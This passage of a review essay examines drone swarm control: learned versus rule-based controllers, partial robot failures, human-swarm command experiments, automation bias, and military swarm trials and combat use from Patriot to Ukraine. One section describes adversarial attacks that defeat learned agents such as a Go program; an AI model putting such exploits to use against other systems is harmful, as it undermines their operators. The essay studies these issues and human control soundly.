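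*Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) challenges simple rules most directly. It compared a learned controller with several others, including Vásárhelyi's flocking rules, in simulations of 10 to 100 drones among 10 to 50 obstacles. The learned controller succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases. The rule-based controllers got worse as obstacles became denser, and one succeeded less than 10% of the time. Zhou and colleagues think its competing pushes cancelled out, as they did when Brooks's robot stood still in front of a wall. Controllers that plan ahead by solving an optimisation problem did well in open space but also failed in crowded scenes.

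This is good evidence that a learned controller can keep a group together where fixed rules fail. It doesn't settle which kind of controller is better, because all the comparisons were in simulation, where the Brussels networks had also looked good. Rule-based controllers also usually need retuning for each setting, so their results depend on how well someone tuned them. The learned controller did fly real drones, in groups of up to 16, through gates and woodland, and it worked on two types of aircraft without retraining. In a fast race through gates, however, the gap between drones shrank almost to the five centimetres that counted as a collision.

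The learned controller is also hard to explain. It assigns a weight to the influence of each of a drone's six nearest neighbours. Zhou and colleagues trained a simpler model to predict these weights from distance, speed and risk of collision, and it accounted for about 62% of the variation in the weights. The researchers offer no formal safety guarantee for flights with badly degraded sensing or communication. Vásárhelyi's rules may fail more often among dense obstacles, but an engineer can trace each failure to particular terms and settings.

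Designers can also divide the work between the two approaches. In *Distributed Swarm Morphogenesis with Neural Cellular Automata*, Verma, Tzes and Ferrante (2026) use learned local rules to decide where the next robot should join a growing shape, and an existing collision-aware controller to move it there. They simulated several hundred robots and flew the system on small drones that relied on external tracking. With this division, an error in the learned part could spoil the shape without necessarily causing a crash.

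### Robots that half fail

Swarms are reputed to keep working after losing individual machines, and some tests support this. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, eight drones exploring an area in two groups covered 97.7% of it. Coverage was 98.2% in a run where each group lost one drone partway through, and 91.1% when one whole group dropped out. The lost drones in these tests stopped taking part, but real faults are often partial, and a partly working machine can do more harm than one that has stopped completely.

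In 2006, Alan Winfield and Julien Nembrini examined how robots could fail in a swarm that stays together by radio, such as one running the alpha algorithm. If a robot loses all power, the others avoid it as an obstacle. If only its motors fail, its radio continues to signal that it is part of the group. The rule that normally keeps the swarm together then makes the others keep turning back to stay in contact with it, so the broken robot can anchor the whole swarm.

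In a 2013 paper, Jan Dyre Bjerknes and Winfield studied the same problem in a swarm moving towards a beacon. The working robots could eventually pull away from one robot with dead motors, but others might fail in the meantime, and this is more likely in a larger swarm. For example, if each robot has a 1% chance of losing its motors in a given hour, the chance that at least one does so is about 18% in a swarm of 20 and 87% in a swarm of 200. Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that beyond a certain size, adding robots can make such a swarm less reliable, unless the robots can detect failed members and respond to them.

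These results count against the idea that simple swarms are robust by nature, but they also show an advantage of readable rules. Winfield and Nembrini could work out the effect of each fault from the rules. With a neural network, an engineer would mostly have to simulate each fault, and if the network had trained only with healthy neighbours, there would be no reason to expect it to respond well. Designers can add half-broken robots to the training, though, and a network might then learn to ignore them without an explicit rule. None of the learned flocks described here has undergone a comparable study of partial faults.

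### What an arena leaves out

Most of these experiments used between 5 and 40 robots. The e-puck missions lasted two or three minutes and took place on a flat indoor floor under an overhead camera. The outdoor flights also took place at sites the researchers chose, and nobody tried to stop them. No robot carried a weapon, and no bystander entered the test area unexpectedly. The results can therefore help in judging how a robot or a group of robots will move, but they contain no data about the effects of an attack.

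A small number of trials can also easily miss rare failures. Even a drone that crashes on one flight in four has about a 6% chance of completing ten flights in a row. To show with 95% confidence that a drone fails less than once in a thousand flights, a team would need about 3,000 flights without a failure, in conditions like those in which the drone will be used. Few laboratories could fly that many with a single drone, let alone with every size of swarm. Luckcuck and colleagues conclude that testing and simulation alone are not enough to establish that an autonomous robot is correct. In their cloakroom trials, Abeywickrama and colleagues tried to do better by combining testing and simulation with model checking.

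### When someone interferes

An opponent looks for the rare conditions that random tests miss. Fixed rules make this search easier, because anyone who learns them can work out how the machines will respond. Vega and Nowzari present the sheepdog as a model for guiding a swarm. One dog can steer a whole flock because sheep respond to it in a regular way. This regularity helps the shepherd, but it would also help a stranger with a dog. If each drone always moves away from anything that comes close, an outsider may be able to influence where the swarm goes without touching its software.

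Learned controllers can be manipulated even though they are harder to read. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues published experiments with simulated humanoid robots that had learned to play simple contests against each other. They froze a trained player's network and trained a new opponent against it. In one contest, the player had to run past a blocker. The new blocker won 86% of the time, mostly by collapsing into strange postures that made the runner stumble without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time. The blocker's training had produced movements that the runner had never encountered in its own training and that disrupted the runner's control of its body.

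Later researchers found the same weakness in a far stronger system. In 2023, Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program well above the best human players. Amateurs could beat their program, yet a person could learn its strategy and use it against KataGo without a computer's help. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of defending Go programs against such attacks, and newly trained attackers beat all three. Very strong average performance is therefore little evidence of how well a system will perform against someone searching for a weakness.

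Humanoids and Go differ greatly from drones, and these attackers could play against a frozen copy of their victim as often as they liked. A real opponent might never get a copy, or might get one only by recovering a crashed drone. The experiments also don't show that learned controllers are easier to exploit than fixed rules, since nobody has run the same attack on both kinds of swarm. They do show that an attacker can defeat a network without understanding it, because it can be enough that the network always responds in the same way.

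Jamming is a cruder form of interference that affects swarms with either written or learned rules if their drones exchange positions by radio, as Vásárhelyi's do. Drones that detect one another only with their own cameras, like those of Zhang and colleagues, do not need these messages, but they can lose sight of each other behind an obstacle.

### Predictable to the owner and to the enemy

A commander needs to predict a swarm's behavior to use it lawfully, but an opponent would also like to predict it. If safety required complete predictability, the safest swarm would also be the easiest to defeat, and armed forces would have a reason to prefer controllers whose behavior nobody can predict.

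One response is to keep the rules secret. This works until an adversary captures a drone, and a dozen rules are easier to infer from watching a swarm than a large network is. Secrecy also prevents outside inspectors and other states from checking the rules, although easy checking was supposed to be an advantage of simple rules. Cryptographers faced a similar choice and generally decided to publish their methods and keep only the keys secret. They assume that an enemy will eventually learn how a system works, and they design it to be safe anyway.

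A swarm can partly follow that example, because its commander and the enemy usually need to predict different things. The enemy gains most from knowing a drone's next turn, while the commander mainly needs to know the swarm's limits, such as where it can go and when it will land. Suppose every drone searches a box ten kilometres wide and picks each new heading at random, while a monitor turns it back at the edge. Even an enemy who knows all this can't predict where any drone will be in five minutes. The commander can't either, but can be confident that all the drones will stay in the box if the monitors work.

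This separation works well for a search that harms nobody. With an armed swarm, random headings would also affect which objects the drones reach first, and so possibly whom they attack. The commander would then have to be sure that attacking anything the drones might select, anywhere in the box and at any time before they land, would be lawful. A smaller box and a shorter flight make that easier to judge, but an enemy who discovers these limits would know where the swarm must be.

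## Experiments with people who command swarms

A commander who knows where a swarm can go and when it will land may still need to redirect or recall it in flight. Whether that works depends partly on which orders the drones accept and partly on what one person can notice and decide in time.

### What a person can order

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consider it impossible and counterproductive for a person to steer every machine in a swarm directly. People therefore give orders to the group, and software turns them into tasks for each drone. Scharre's *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) describes the four arrangements that Verbruggen also lists. They differ in what a person can order, see and stop.

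| Arrangement | Example of an order | What the operator can follow | How a recall reaches the drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central: one planner gives every drone its task | "Drone 7, search the north pier" | Each drone's task and reported position | Through the planner, while its radio links work |
| Hierarchical: squad leaders pass tasks down | "Second squad, search the harbour" | Each squad's task | Through the squad leaders, if none is lost |
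| Consensus: drones vote or bid for tasks | "Search these five beaches" | The tasks, and who took each one once the drones agree | By a message that the drones pass on to one another |
| Emergent: each drone reacts to its neighbours | "Spread out" | The group's outline and movement | By a broadcast to every drone, if they carry radios |

Scharre notes that a central planner can reach a good plan quickly but needs radio links that carry a lot of data. A fully decentralised swarm can do without those links but may be harder to control, because its specific actions aren't necessarily predictable. Drones without a working radio can't receive a recall order, so the operator has to rely on limits set before launch.

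*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) lists several ways to command a swarm: broadcasts, orders to a chosen subgroup, changes to the robots' rule settings, and direct control of a few leaders. In *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues compared giving instructions to selected robots with placing beacons in the swarm's surroundings to influence it.

Robots in a swarm may or may not recognise their leader. In one comparison in Sycara (2016), *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, an order spread through the swarm in 20 rounds when the robots recognised the leader and passed its order on, but took 4,000 rounds when they averaged their movements with those of their neighbours, including the leader. The slower method coped better with errors, but an operator who used it for an urgent order would wait a long time to see any effect.

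### Orders that come too soon

Researchers who study independent robots usually assume that a robot performs worse when nobody attends to it. They call the time it can safely go without attention its neglect tolerance. If a robot can work alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of help, one person can look after at most six robots, because there is time to help five others while the first one works.

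An order given to a swarm too soon after the previous one can lead to a worse outcome than the same order given later. The machines need time to adjust to one another after each order, and a new order can interrupt them. This finding is called neglect benevolence.

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people guided 40 simulated ground robots around a 100-by-100-metre field to find 40 targets. Participants could stop the robots, send them a heading, or switch on rules like Reynolds's that kept neighbours between 1.5 and 3 metres apart. Each robot received the heading with a random error, which it corrected by averaging with its neighbours every two seconds. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm found few targets.

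Every participant worked under three conditions. One had no delay. In another, orders took 10 seconds to reach the robots and the picture on the screen was 10 seconds old. The third had the same delays, but the screen also showed where each robot would soon be.

| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with predicted positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Orders given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
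| Connectedness of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Because the delay made people wait, the swarm held together better. Each new heading brought back errors that the robots needed several rounds of averaging to remove. But participants found fewer targets with the delay, so the experiment is better evidence that frequent orders disrupt the swarm than that waiting improves the overall result. Walker and colleagues also point out that two identical orders can have drastically different effects, depending on the swarm's state when they arrive.

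The predictive display recovered most of the lost targets. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, though a study of 21 people could easily miss a moderate difference. The display extended each robot's current course in a straight line only up to the moment when the latest order would take effect, so it helped people see where the swarm would be at that moment but not what the order would do to it.

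### Finding the right moment

Waiting can save time. Suppose a tight group of drones is spreading out into a ring with a radius of 100 metres. Each drone's outward speed, in metres per second, is a tenth of the distance in metres it still has to go. Just after they start, the operator decides that a radius of 50 metres would be better.

If the operator gives the order at once, the drones slow down early and take 39 seconds to get within a metre of the new ring. If the operator waits 6.7 seconds, the drones are already 49 metres out, and the order keeps them near there. Waiting 20 seconds is too long, because the ring has grown to 86 metres by then and the whole manoeuvre takes 56 seconds.

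Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that this effect exists for a class of linear systems and designed an algorithm that finds the best time to give an order. Sycara describes the class as all stable linear systems whose rules don't change over time, which includes the ring. Sycara also shows a swarm that split when the operator sent it to a new goal immediately, so that only four robots arrived, whereas all of them arrived when the order came later. In a test with robots changing formation in a room, the best time for the order was 20.6 seconds, and 10.0 seconds was too early.

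In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that participants learned to come close to the best moment to give an order. Displays helped when they showed the quantities the robots were trying to agree on. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests using three measures to estimate whether a swarm is ready for another order: the time since the last one, how accurately the swarm is following its heading, and how well it is holding together.

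The proof and the algorithm apply only to swarms with linear rules. A rule that applies only to neighbours within five metres isn't linear, so an operator can't use either one to decide when to redirect a flock like Reynolds's. Waiting is also the wrong approach in an emergency. If a boat full of people comes into view, the operator may need every drone to break off at once, even if the formation falls apart. Walker's ground robots could stop by switching off their motors, but a drone in the air needs a different stop order, such as "hover" or "fly home". Engineers would have to check that twenty drones can follow that order at the same time without colliding.

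### When the operator has too much influence

Giving an operator more power over a swarm doesn't always improve the result. *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) describes a simulated swarm that chooses a site much as honeybees choose a nest. Robots explore, return to a hub and recruit others to the sites they have found. The operator places beacons on a map. A weak beacon attracts most exploring robots that come near it. A strong beacon also sends out robots waiting at the hub and makes them ignore sites elsewhere.

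The researchers then simulated an operator who wanted the best site but didn't know that traps surrounded it. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots with weak beacons and at least 80% with strong ones. In another test, the operator had false information about which site was best. Strong beacons could make the swarm choose any site, while weak ones more often let it choose the best one.

On its own, however, the swarm picked the best of 48 sites only 39% of the time, so a well-informed operator could have helped. A swarm that resists bad orders will also resist some good ones. For an armed swarm, it would make sense to let the drones discount advice about where to search but have them always obey an order to stop.

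### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The largest field test of a single operator came from OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Teams sent ground robots and small drones through mock towns at US Army training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team's commanders at the final exercise in November 2021 and concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm.

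Two commanders mostly took turns commanding the swarm. They worked in a room without a view of the vehicles and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. Sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise around them. Every five seconds, software used these readings to estimate their workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. About 3% of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) reached that level. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions.

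Some periods were more difficult than the average. On one day, distinguished visitors came to watch, and the plan was to keep as many of 91 real vehicles moving as possible. The commander was overloaded in 16% of the workload estimates made while the visitors watched, compared with 5% of those made afterwards. The highest estimate came while the commander was working out which drones were stuck over the launch area, and whether those flying home had finished their tasks or been put out of action by the exercise's simulated hazards.

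The longest overload came the next day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The communication network had failed repeatedly, and the team was restarting its systems with just 30 simulated vehicles. Later in the same session, the commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles at work, and the estimates mostly stayed in the normal range. These episodes suggest that not knowing the swarm's state, or dealing with faulty equipment, can be harder than supervising many machines.

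Automation made the low average possible. The commander chose a "tactic", such as observing a building, and a central dispatcher picked suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles planned their own routes, avoided obstacles and could replace one another when batteries ran low. Much of the mission was planned before launch. One commander lost trust in the dispatcher, which was mixing real and simulated vehicles, and had to choose vehicles by hand. The commander reported feeling "red lined" as a result. A wrong choice could have endangered people in the launch area.

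Because of that central dispatcher, the vehicles were only partly a swarm in the strict sense. They also planned routes instead of running minimal-cognition controllers, so the results can't show whether a person could command a hundred insect-like machines. Printed tags stood in for people, hazards and clues, so recognition was easy and the commanders never had to judge whether a blurred figure was a civilian.

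The commander shared the work with other team members, who changed batteries, watched for danger in the field and told the commander which tactics to use. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided its people into five roles. Its "swarm commander" set objectives, and a separate operator directly commanded the swarm.

The workload figures also have weaknesses. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. An eye tracker wouldn't fit under the headset, so Adams and colleagues used average visual workload values from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter failed in every session. Stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical work, and the commanders usually rated their workload lower than the software did. The 3% is therefore a rough figure for two experts and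 can't be used to predict how an ordinary soldier would do.

On the windy second day, the commander launched real drones at 13:31, but the display wasn't receiving their positions, and the commander couldn't issue orders until the data returned. Some of the older drones began dropping out of the sky almost immediately, but the commander didn't start trying to recall that model until 13:37. In a live operation, a similar fault could leave a commander who has the authority to stop an attack unable to do so for about six minutes.

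### Keeping track of a changing flock

Swarms also change size as drones fail or join. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested 34 people with seven-second videos of simulated drones following Reynolds's rules. Partway through each video, one drone vanished, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental effort from 1 to 7. In one study, flock size ranged from 4 to 20 drones and changed by two between videos. In the other, it ranged from 8 to 24 and changed by as many as 16.

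When a flock shrank slightly, people tended to report more effort than they did for a flock that had been that size all along. When it grew slightly, they reported the same effort or less. When the flock changed by eight or more, these differences disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after reductions. An operator who has just lost two drones may therefore not immediately find the swarm easier to watch.

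The effects were modest, and software could report a missing drone automatically, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge. The task tested whether people noticed what had happened to a rule-based flock, not whether they could predict what it would do next.

### Do written rules help an operator see ahead?

None of these experiments compared how well people predict rule-based and learned swarms. Knowing the rules might not help much, because an operator has no time in flight to work through twelve rules for each of twenty drones. Sycara reports that people recognise swarm behaviour from visible regularities, such as machines moving in the same direction at the same speed, and that few of these are visible when a swarm changes formation. A learned flock that moves smoothly could be easier to follow than a rule-based one that keeps splitting and re-forming.

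A fair experiment would compare a small and a large hand-written controller with a small and a large learned one, to separate the effect of size from that of origin. The swarms would need to have the same number of drones, carry the same sensors and perform the task about equally well. Half of the participants would study a description of the controller, and everyone would practise by watching video of the swarm flying. The video would then freeze, and participants would mark where the swarm would be 30 seconds later, say whether it would split, and rate their confidence. Some trials should include strong wind, a failed drone or an unfamiliar obstacle, because good predictions in ordinary flight could make people overconfident.

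The experiment should also ask participants what the swarm would do if they redirected it at that moment. Researchers could measure attention by logging clicks and eye movements, as in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms*, where participants tracked moving triangles. If people who had studied the rules predicted no better than those who hadn't, readable rules would still help inspectors before launch but would be of little use to operators during a mission. To detect a rise in correct answers from 60% to 70%, researchers would need roughly 360 independent answers in each group.

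### When the person has only a veto

In some designs, the machines propose actions and a person approves or blocks them. Suppose twenty rescue drones each flag one object a minute, and an operator needs ten seconds to check a picture. The operator can check only six of the twenty requests each minute. The other fourteen join a growing queue if the drones must wait for approval, or go ahead unchecked if the drones act unless the operator objects. With the delays in Walker's experiment, a drone flying at 15 m/s would travel 300 metres between an event and the arrival of a veto, even if the operator decided instantly.

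People may not properly check a machine's advice even when they have time, because they tend to rely on it despite contradictory evidence, a tendency known as automation bias. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, with or without a computer aid. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although accurate instruments contradicted it. The students weren't supervising a swarm, and none of the swarm experiments above measured this bias. The OFFSET commander who stopped trusting the dispatcher had the opposite problem, which increased the commander's workload.

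van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, argue that a person who gets too little time or information to intervene was never in control. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, reaches a similar view in a review of research on human-swarm teaming for disaster response. Longo argues that control depends on whether operators can understand, contest and answer for what the system does. If they can't, they may merely rubber-stamp its proposals and then take the blame for failures that designers or managers caused.

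The display matters because software has already filtered and ranked what the operator sees. During a flood, the display might highlight a survivor's body heat but blend an uncertain area into one reassuring colour. Longo recommends showing conflicting data and the uncertainty in the software's output. The review contains no new experiment, and Longo calls its design proposals working hypotheses. The OFFSET sessions give them some support, since workload peaked when the commander couldn't tell the vehicles' state.

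Longo is also wary of systems that monitor operators' bodies and give the swarm more autonomy when the operators seem overloaded. Operators may not know why control has shifted or how to take it back. In the OFFSET data, stress made the software overestimate how hard a commander was working, so a system that relied on such estimates might take decisions away from someone who was anxious but still able to make them.

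Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest making as many moral decisions as possible before the mission and reserving real-time control for late adjustments. This gives people time to think, but they know less about who will be in the area when the drones arrive.

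## What military trials and use in war show

Militaries have long made the main decisions about some weapons before a mission. Whoever lays a sea mine decides where it will lie and what will set it off, perhaps months before a ship arrives. Lundgren and Wood note that anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, have likewise met the usual definition of an autonomous weapon for decades. Such weapons have been in service long enough to show when simple rules let people predict well enough what a weapon will do, and when they don't. The record for swarms is shorter, and much of it comes from companies that sell them.

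### Mines, radar-homing drones and ship guns

A contact mine explodes when a hull strikes it, and an influence mine explodes when it detects a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure. Both are easy to predict, and little at sea besides ships will trigger them. But a ferry can set them off just as a warship can, and they keep working after the war ends. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and 44 men died.

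Governments responded mainly with limits on time and place. The 1907 Hague Convention on sea mines bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control, and it requires anchored ones to become harmless if they break loose. Both limits depend on a mechanism inside the mine, much as a flying swarm's boundary depends on its software.

Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target. It dives at radars of the types its users have chosen. Its targets are easier to foresee than a mine's, since few civilian objects send out the signal of an air-defence radar. But the signal doesn't show what is near the radar, which may stand in an empty field or beside a block of flats, and the crew may move the radar after the Harpy takes off. A commander therefore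 has to judge the likely harm to civilians at every place in the search area where a radar might be over several hours.

Phalanx, the American ship gun, has a much smaller area to cover. In automatic mode, it fires at fast objects that its radar detects approaching the ship, with a crew present to switch it off. In a 1996 exercise near Hawaii, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft instead of the target it was towing. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire while the aircraft was still within the gun's reach. The gun's rules were simple and well known, but they were safe only if people kept friendly aircraft out of the area where they applied.

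### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies whatever the radar tracks, and operators can approve or stop an attack. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members, and on 2 April they hit an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that appeared to be targeting the pilot's plane.

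The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot system's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The Tornado's flight path met the broad criteria for that class. The signal that should have identified the aircraft as friendly was probably not working, and the Patriot crew lacked a link to the wider air picture. The crew had about a minute to decide, and its training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

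Engineers had written these criteria rather than having a network learn them, so someone could have read them beforehand and asked which friendly aircraft might meet them over Iraq. Readable rules help only if someone checks them against the place where the weapon will be used.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and noted that its operators had learned to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 Iraq fired few missiles, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. A system that misidentified a friendly aircraft on one mission in 20,000 would make about two such errors in 41,000 missions. The person who was supposed to catch them relied on a screen that showed the software's own classification.

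### Perdix and Golden Horde

Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, uses the term "drones en masse" for groups that are not true swarms because people coordinate all their actions, live or in advance. Observers can find it hard to tell the two apart. Kallenborn cites the drone show at the 2018 Winter Olympics as an example of complex swarm behaviour, but Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, writes that those drones flew set patterns and did not interact.

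Perdix has a better claim to be a swarm. In October 2016, three American fighter jets released 103 small, unarmed Perdix drones over California. Some accounts date the test to 2017 because the Pentagon announced it that January. According to the Pentagon, the drones had no leader, shared decisions and adjusted their formation as drones joined or left. People gave the group its tasks. An official who oversaw the programme told reporters that the drones would "do their own thing", but Verbruggen called the displays of that period proto-swarms at best. Most outdoor tests used few drones, took place in simple surroundings and relied on computers outside the drones.

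Golden Horde, a US Air Force programme, gave guided bombs a playbook of behaviours that people had approved in advance. Software chose among them according to what the bombs detected. The bombs could attack only targets on an approved list, and other rules kept them away from forbidden areas. The playbook resembles a small set of fixed rules, although the bombs were not insect-like robots.

In its first test, in December 2020, an aircraft released two of these bombs. Verbruggen reports that the mission failed because the bombs hit the wrong target. According to the Air Force, the bombs communicated and chose their targets correctly, but a software-loading error kept the new instructions from reaching their navigation systems. Both bombs therefore flew to a fallback location that planners had set beforehand.

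Proving the playbook correct would not have prevented this, because the fault lay between the playbook and the navigation system. Although the bombs missed their chosen targets, the fallback limited the consequences by sending them to a place that people had already considered. This kind of predictability is useful when other software fails. The Air Force reported that tests of four and six bombs in 2021 went as planned.

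### Trials in 2025 and 2026

American trials have since moved towards cheap drones that companies can supply in large numbers. In August 2025, drone makers and software firms brought their products to T-REX, a Pentagon event held in an Indiana field. Defense One (2025) reported tests there of autonomous strikes and of the next steps towards mass, coordinated drone warfare.

On 8 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator commanded four small drones against a column of inflatable tanks, and explosives destroyed the tanks almost simultaneously. Officials called it the first armed drone swarm on American soil, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). It was a swarm only in the looser military sense, because one drone led the other three. When asked, an official did not say whether the drones used AI.

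The demonstration was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition. For the summer round, according to DefenseScoop, each group had to fly at least four drones at once and complete whole missions autonomously, using equipment from several suppliers. In June, the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white civilian Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated area, and the human commanders refused. This account comes from an unnamed defence official in InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a Bloomberg article. The official thought the software had fallen back on its earlier training to spot white Toyota pickups in the desert.

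If the official's explanation is correct, the fault was in learned recognition, not in how the drones flew. A rescue drone that mistakes a rock for a boat makes the same kind of error. Because the pickups were outside the area, a fixed rule that discarded every target beyond the boundary would have blocked these proposals however badly the network performed, but it would not have protected a white pickup parked inside.

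Kallenborn has argued that armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction, partly because they can't adequately distinguish civilian from military targets. The June test gives some support to that concern, but the official did not say how many targets the drones proposed, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate. The commanders' refusals show that human approval can work when people have time and a reason to be suspicious. The commanders knew they were testing prototypes, which probably made automation bias less likely.

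InternetUA also describes a demonstration by the company Auterion on a Maryland farm. An operator marked five points on a tank in the lead drone's camera image and pressed a button. Five drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank with chalk charges. At 20 m/s, that takes ten seconds, so less can change during the flight than during the hours a Harpy spends searching. Auterion has also flown two groups of 11 drones at the same time.

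Some European tests have involved only one drone. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone chose and struck its target with the help of a map that a person had drawn.

Less is publicly known about Chinese trials. Verbruggen mentions a reported flight of 67 drones in 2016. In January 2026, Chinese state television broadcast a claim that one soldier could control more than 200 drones. Footage of many drones in formation doesn't show how much the drones decide for themselves, and the large Chinese light shows that commentators sometimes cite are entirely pre-programmed.

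### Gaza in 2021

Israel's use of drones in Gaza in May 2021 is often called the first use of a drone swarm in combat. Defense One's *Israel’s Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021) described it as "a true drone swarm". The main source was an officer in the unit that flew the drones, whom the Israeli press identified only by an initial. TURDEF's *Israel Uses AI-Controlled Drone Swarms in Combat* repeats the officer's account of more than 30 missions in which the drones gathered intelligence and helped other aircraft attack.

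According to a *Times of Israel* report that UAS Vision republished, each small drone watched its own patch of ground, and other forces carried out the strikes. Defense Update instead describes a unit that sought and destroyed targets itself. If the drones only watched, a wrong decision by their software might leave a gap in coverage, but someone else would still have to decide to fire. The number of drones in each group and the software that divided up the ground are not public. The Israeli drone expert Tal Inbar doubted that these were clearly the first swarm attacks.

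### Ukraine and Russia

The best-documented drone groups in combat use software from Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine. A Ukrainian officer told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 about using it more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) repeats the officer's figures. Other units had flown up to eight drones together, tests had involved up to 25, and a mission needed a crew of three instead of nine.

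Typically, one drone scouts and two carry bombs. The scout maps the route, and the software chooses which bomber acts and when. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of the same newspaper report, this choice depends on each bomber's distance from the target, battery charge and remaining bombs. The drones continue until they recognise that the target has been destroyed, so a recognition error could prolong an attack as well as misdirect it.

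Accounts differ on what the operator approves. In *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the operator orders strikes on targets marked in the scout's video and can call off the mission. The newspaper text in Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* describes an operator who gives the drones a zone to search "and the command to engage when it is spotted". That could mean that the operator waits for the scout to find something, such as a particular trench, and judges it before giving the order. It could also mean that the operator judges the zone, gives the order in advance, and trusts the software to recognise what is there, with the order taking effect when the software finds a match.

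Serhii Kupriienko, the head of Swarmer, calls a group of drones a swarm only if every member knows everything about the others and can decide without a leader, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Sharing that much information gets much harder as the group grows. If each drone sends its own report to every other drone, three drones send 6 streams of messages, 25 send 600 and 100 send 9,900. Engineers can reduce the traffic, but SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that early missions did overload their networks this way.

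It is unclear how common such groups are. Ukraine's Arms Monitor found that some writers describe tests or isolated cases, while others describe regular use. Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop these systems, write in *NATO Drones* that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. Yet RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), a commentary from a British defence think tank, states that swarms have not flown "on any meaningful scale" over Ukraine's battlefields. Both claims may be true, because the missions Swarmer's software supported did not necessarily involve several drones coordinating. Auterion's chief executive told Bloomberg that drones with its technology had made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, but those drones struck one at a time.

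Russia has sent far more drones at once, with little sign of coordination. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an opinion article, describes raids by hundreds of Shahed-type drones on assigned routes. It finds no public evidence that the drones reassign targets after losses or regroup in response to what they detect, though some may relay communications for the others. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a smaller Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, and Ukrainian observers described several flying together. These reports come from Russia's opponent and don't show how much the drones coordinated.

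Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which hit Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025, used 117 drones but wasn't a swarm in the strict sense either. Militarnyi attributes its success to eighteen months of planning, although the drones had some automatic guidance. Both the Shahed raids and Spiderweb show that an attack by many drones can have large effects without any emergent behaviour. Those effects depend on the plan, the intelligence behind it and the condition of each drone, and little on the mathematics of flocking.

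### What jamming changes

A remotely piloted drone uses radio to send pictures to its operator and receive commands. When jamming drowns out these signals, the drone can only do what it was programmed to do, such as fly home, wait for the signal to return, or carry on.

Jamming therefore gives designers a strong reason to put more decisions on board, but it doesn't force them to let a drone attack without its operator. RUSI's commentary mentions drones that could return automatically when they meet electronic interference. This simple rule keeps the decision to attack with people, but it also lets an opponent who can jam the link stop the mission, which armed forces don't want.

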